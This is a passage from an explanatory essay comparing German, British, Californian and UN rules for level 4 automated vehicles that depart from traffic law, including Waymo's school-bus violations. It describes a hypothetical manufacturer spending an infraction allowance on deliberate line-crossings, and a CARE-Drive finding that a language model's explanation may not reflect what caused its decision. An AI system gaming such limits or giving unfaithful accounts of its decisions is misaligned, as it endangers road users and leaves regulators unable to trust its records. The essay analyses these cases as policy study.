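Germany gives part of the authority to a remote human. Its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, has covered level 4 cars since a 2021 amendment. These cars may drive only in operating areas that the authorities have approved. Section 1e requires them to be able to obey the traffic rules for drivers without help. If a car can continue its trip only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal-risk state by stopping in the safest place it can and switching on its hazard lights.

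The trip can then go on in three steps.

1. The car proposes one or more manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, a person outside the car, and sends data about the situation.
2. Under section 1f, the supervisor must assess the manoeuvre. If the data are good enough for a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic safety, the supervisor must release it.
3. The car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

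The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre. The car must check it and, if it would endanger anybody, refuse it and stay in or return to the minimal-risk state.

The official reasons for the amendment, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/27439*, give examples of manoeuvres a supervisor might release, including driving through a traffic light stuck on red and using the oncoming lane to pass a crashed car. They also discuss a stationary obstacle on a two-lane road with a solid line, where human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round one after another. The supervisor's task is to release a manoeuvre as permissible in the particular situation, even though it would violate the rules in the abstract. On this view, the supervisor seems to establish that the manoeuvre is lawful in that situation, which is more than forgiving a breach.

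The procedure covers part of the six-condition test for departures. A blocked road counts as a reason, and the words "only by breaking" rule out a departure when there is a lawful alternative, which arguably includes taking another route. But the procedure does not expressly require the departure to be no larger than necessary. The standard "does not endanger traffic safety" is also nearly as hard to measure as the Delft guideline's requirement that safety be "fully maintained".

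The human supervisor and the car each check a manoeuvre before it is released. These checks are not fully independent, because the supervisor sees the road through the car's sensors. If a hedge hides a motorcycle from the cameras, both the supervisor and the car will miss it.

One supervisor may look after several cars if the supervisor can fulfill their duty to each one. If each car needs a release once every ten hours of driving and each release takes three minutes, a supervisor with 20 cars would be busy for six minutes an hour on average. But a power cut that disables the traffic lights across a district could stop all 20 cars at once, and the last one would wait nearly an hour.

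The procedure is also useless in an emergency. According to the official reasons, the car should deal with sudden disturbances by itself, and the Act requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics. Neither text states whether the system may cross a solid line to save somebody, so the answer presumably depends on the German law of necessity.

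#### A person or a company?

The supervisor has to be a natural person. According to the Deutscher Bundestag document, an institution may not hold the role because its internal organisation could interfere with the supervisor's duties. However, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom asks for companies to be allowed to act as supervisor, with clearly assigned internal roles, so that fleets can grow more easily.

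A named individual is easy to trace, but one who follows a company script and has 40 seconds for each request answers for a decision that others have largely made. Making the company the supervisor would move responsibility closer to the people who write the script and set the workload. It would satisfy the tracing condition only if the company still had to record who released each manoeuvre and what that person knew. The manufacturer must already offer training for supervisors, and the licensing authority may ask for proof of their qualifications.

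German law makes the keeper, usually the owner or the operating company, mainly responsible for damages. The keeper must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks, and the keeper is normally liable for that person's fault. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service, considers victims well protected under these rules but finds the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers unclear. It describes the law as of 28 May 2026 and still places level 4 cars under the sections added in 2021. The Bundestag had passed a further amendment on 26 March, and the committee changes listed in the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) do not change the supervisor's role.

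### Britain: an acceptably low risk of infractions

Britain relies on the regulator's approval. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so "safely and legally". It travels safely if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

Accepting a low risk of infractions makes sense for errors, since even a good car will occasionally misread a sign, but such a rule doesn't separate errors from deliberate choices. If a regulator accepts two infractions in 10,000 miles and a car commits one by mistake, the manufacturer could use up the other by programming the car to cross solid lines to pass slow cyclists. The total would stay within the limit, although no public body had agreed that a passenger's lateness is a good enough reason to cross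 the line. Regulators can prevent this by making manufacturers declare every planned departure separately from the errors they expect.

The Act also provides for a Statement of Safety Principles, to which the transport secretary must have particular regard when applying the test. The British government's consultation of 17 June 2026 contains a draft with ten principles. Under the first, cars must obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including road markings. Under another, evidence from human drivers should come from people who follow traffic rules. A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to defend crossing a line on the road by showing that most local drivers do it.

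Under the draft, cars should obey road markings and also minimise risk to everyone, but it does not rank its principles or settle what cars should do when these two conflict. No principle lets a remote worker authorise a forbidden manoeuvre. However, cars should respond to instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials, so a police officer at the scene could presumably wave a car across a line it is normally forbidden to cross.

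The principles are not yet in force and may still change. The consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and CMS expects the full regime in the second half of 2027.

The British rules on responsibility are clearer than those on departures. Section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* generally protects the user-in-charge, a person in a position to control the vehicle but not controlling it, from criminal liability for how the car drives itself. The company behind the car, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, can face sanctions if the car commits an infraction. The company must also appoint a manager to provide the information regulators require. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety* adds that companies face criminal penalties if they fail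 to disclose safety data.

A nominated manager gives investigators somebody to ask, but whether this satisfies the tracing condition depends on what the manager knows. A manager who can only forward questions to the engineers probably could not have foreseen what the car would do.

### California and the United Nations

California police used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule, because tickets for such violations go to drivers. Since July 2026, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not itself a fine, but the department issues the permits for driverless cars and can restrict or suspend them.

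This system supervises cars after the event and authorises nothing in advance. A remote worker may help a stuck car, but that advice does not make a violation lawful. A roadside officer can't tell whether a car crossed the line because its software misread the marking or because an engineer decided it should. The department would have to find that out from the company's records.

The planned UN regulation on automated driving systems would apply at an earlier stage, setting common safety requirements for approving vehicles. It would also require manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a structured safety case and report on how their cars perform in use. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation, if adopted, to come into force in early 2027.

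A regulation that approves types of vehicle cannot permit a manoeuvre that national traffic law forbids. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, requires the system, while active, to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is driving.

### The cyclist under each regime

The cyclist in the scenario rides at 20 km/h on a road with a double line, and the opposite lane is empty. The table shows what a level 4 car could lawfully do. The British row assumes the new regime is in force.

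| Regime | Behind the cyclist | When the car may cross | Who answers if it crosses anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Follows | After the supervisor's release, if the trip cannot continue lawfully | The keeper for damages, and possibly the supervisor or manufacturer |
| Britain | Follows | If the cyclist slows to 10 mph (16 km/h) or less and the road is clear | The authorised self-driving entity |
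| California | Follows | No exception for passing cyclists | The manufacturer, through a notice to the department |
| UN regulation | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |

The car can't pass a cyclist within the lane in Germany either. Traffic rules there require at least 1.5 metres of clearance in town and 2 metres elsewhere, and a 3-metre lane leaves only about half a metre.

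The German procedure does not help the late passenger, because the trip can continue lawfully at 20 km/h, and it would not help at 5 km/h either. A supervisor could not change this, because the procedure applies only when there is no lawful way forward, however slow. If the cyclist fell off and the bicycle blocked the lane, the car would have to stop and could then ask its supervisor for permission to go round.

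In Britain, by contrast, whether the exception applies depends on the cyclist's speed. The car can measure that speed and apply the exception within a second, without human approval. Where legislators can describe a common situation this precisely, a written exception seems better than a remote supervisor, who would have to answer the same question thousands of times and might answer it inconsistently.

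### Waymo and the school buses

Rules on stopping for school buses are about as close to a hard constraint as traffic law gets, because they leave drivers almost no room for judgement. In Texas, drivers must stop for a bus displaying its stop signals and wait until it moves off, the signals end or the bus driver waves them on. Such a rule is a good test of how well regulators can enforce a hard constraint on a fleet.

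In October 2025, the regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. One of its cars in Atlanta had stopped at a school bus and then driven around the front of it while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes by early December, including some after Waymo said it had changed the software. That month, Waymo recalled just over 3,000 cars to update their software. The district continued to report violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

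The evidence points to an error rather than a deliberate departure from the rule. The recall treated the behaviour as a software defect, whereas Tesla's rolling stops were a feature that worked as its designers intended. A car that stops and then drives on may appear to be breaking the rule on purpose, but a car that wrongly classifies the bus as having finished its stop will also treat the road as open. Ranking the school-bus rule at the very top of a rulebook would not prevent that error, because a planner can follow a rule only while it detects that the rule applies.

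A ban on departures therefore works only when the car recognises the situation. The case also suggests that tickets do little to deter a fleet operator. Nineteen fines would mean little to a large company, and each would apply to one car, although every car with the same software may have the same fault. A recall covers all of them, but the one in this case did not end the violations.

The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating near its schools while buses were picking up and dropping off children. According to the Deutscher Bundestag document, German law lets authorities exclude places where a car cannot follow the rules, such as level crossings without barriers, and still allow the car to operate elsewhere. A regulator could similarly exclude school-bus routes at pickup and drop-off times and readmit the cars once tests show that the fault is gone.

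The 19 cases alone don't show whether Waymo's cars passed stopped buses more often than human drivers do, because that depends on how many stopped buses the cars met. The comparison would help show how much danger the fault created. It is less relevant to whether the company had to fix the fault, since the law does not allow drivers to pass these buses even occasionally.

### What a record of a departure should contain

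A regulator who wants to separate errors from choices needs records of what the software's actions were meant to achieve. The table lists five things to record, with invented figures for the broken-down lorry in the earlier example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Solid centre line, with its location and the legal text stored in the car |
| Reason | A stationary lorry with its hazard lights on has blocked the lane for 4 minutes |
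| Alternatives | Waiting: no sign of movement. Turning round: the road is too narrow |
| Predicted risk | 110 metres of clear road needed and 180 measured, with the estimated risk to each road user and the approved limit |
| Outcome | 6.7 seconds in the opposite lane, nearest oncoming car 140 metres away, nobody had to brake |

The record should also include the software version and, if a person approved the manoeuvre, that person's identity and the images they saw. The car should store everything except the outcome before it starts to move. Otherwise the company could change the reason or the risk estimate after learning how the manoeuvre went.

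Under section 1g of the StVG, a German keeper must store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration, weather, software version, the times at which a supervisor released manoeuvres, and commands sent to the car from outside. The keeper must store them when the supervisor intervenes, when the car changes lane or swerves unexpectedly, when operations are disrupted, and in accidents and near misses. The official reasons expressly mention crossing a solid line to get round an obstacle as an event to record.

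An investigator can use these data to establish that a supervisor released a manoeuvre at 8.14 and that the car crossed the line at 20 km/h. But the list does not expressly include the rule, the reason, the rejected alternatives or the predicted risk. It covers what others sent to the car, but not the proposal and pictures that the car sent to its supervisor. An investigator needs that proposal and those pictures to judge whether the supervisor's decision was reasonable.

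These fields would also make errors easier to identify. If a car passes a school bus and has stored no planned departure, either it failed to detect that it was breaking a rule or its recording failed. If it has stored one, somebody at the company has to explain why the software contained that plan.

AVs should also record some departures they evaluated and rejected. An AV that waits behind a fallen tree and holds up an ambulance has broken no rule, so the delay would not appear in a log of violations.

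One difficulty is that more recording means more data about where people travel, which is partly why German law limits storage to particular events. Departures on a short approved list would be rare, though, so detailed records of them would add little of this data. The other difficulty is that in Germany the vehicle's keeper holds the data, and the keeper may be the supervisor's employer and the defendant in a lawsuit. People hurt in a crash can demand the data they need for their claims, and the licensing authority can collect data to monitor safety. Still, automatically sending a copy to an independent body would be safer than relying on a company to preserve evidence against itself.

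### Would a court understand the explanation?

The European expert group would let an AV decide by itself to break a rule only if it can explain why. The British draft principles omit explainability because the government thinks other parts of the regulations can deal with it better. Neither position establishes what would make an explanation useful.

Reason scores would probably do little to explain a manoeuvre to a court. Suppose the Delft supervisor records that the driver's score fell to 0.69 and the cyclist's was 0.41 during the overtake. A judge needs to know whether the road was clear, whether the car could have waited and whether the law accepts the reason for the manoeuvre. The judge can't learn any of this from the scores, and the designers themselves set the thresholds behind them. The scores could be more useful to an investigator comparing thousands of manoeuvres. If the passenger's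 score triggers most of a fleet's crossings, the company will struggle to argue that the cars cross for the public good.

Ranked rules are closer to the way lawyers argue. The explanation "The car crossed the line because its lane was blocked, and the rule against waiting behind a blockage ranks higher" contains a rule, a fact and a priority, and a court can dispute each of them. Defeasible logic is clearer still, since it shows which exception defeated the ban and which facts the exception required. But a clear explanation does not show that the ranking was right. If the company ranked making progress above the ban on crossing the line, the record will accurately show that the car followed a bad policy, and the court will have to judge the policy itself.

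A court sometimes doesn't need to know the reason for a departure. Where speeding is a strict liability offence, for example, the reason is relevant only to the penalty, if at all. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper generally has to compensate a victim whether or not anyone was at fault. The reason matters when the keeper's insurer tries to recover the money from the manufacturer, or when prosecutors ask whether the supervisor was negligent.

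Explanations in fluent prose need the most caution. In the *CARE-Drive* experiment, telling a language model to keep its explanation short changed its decision, so the explanation may not reflect what caused the decision. A model that writes its explanation after the event may also produce a better legal argument than the planner's actual basis for the decision. Courts should therefore insist on the values that the planner used at the time, with any prose clearly marked as a summary of them.

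Investigators can also check a recorded reason by rerunning the same software version in simulation with one fact changed. If the car still crosses the line without the broken-down lorry there, the lorry was not the reason it crossed.
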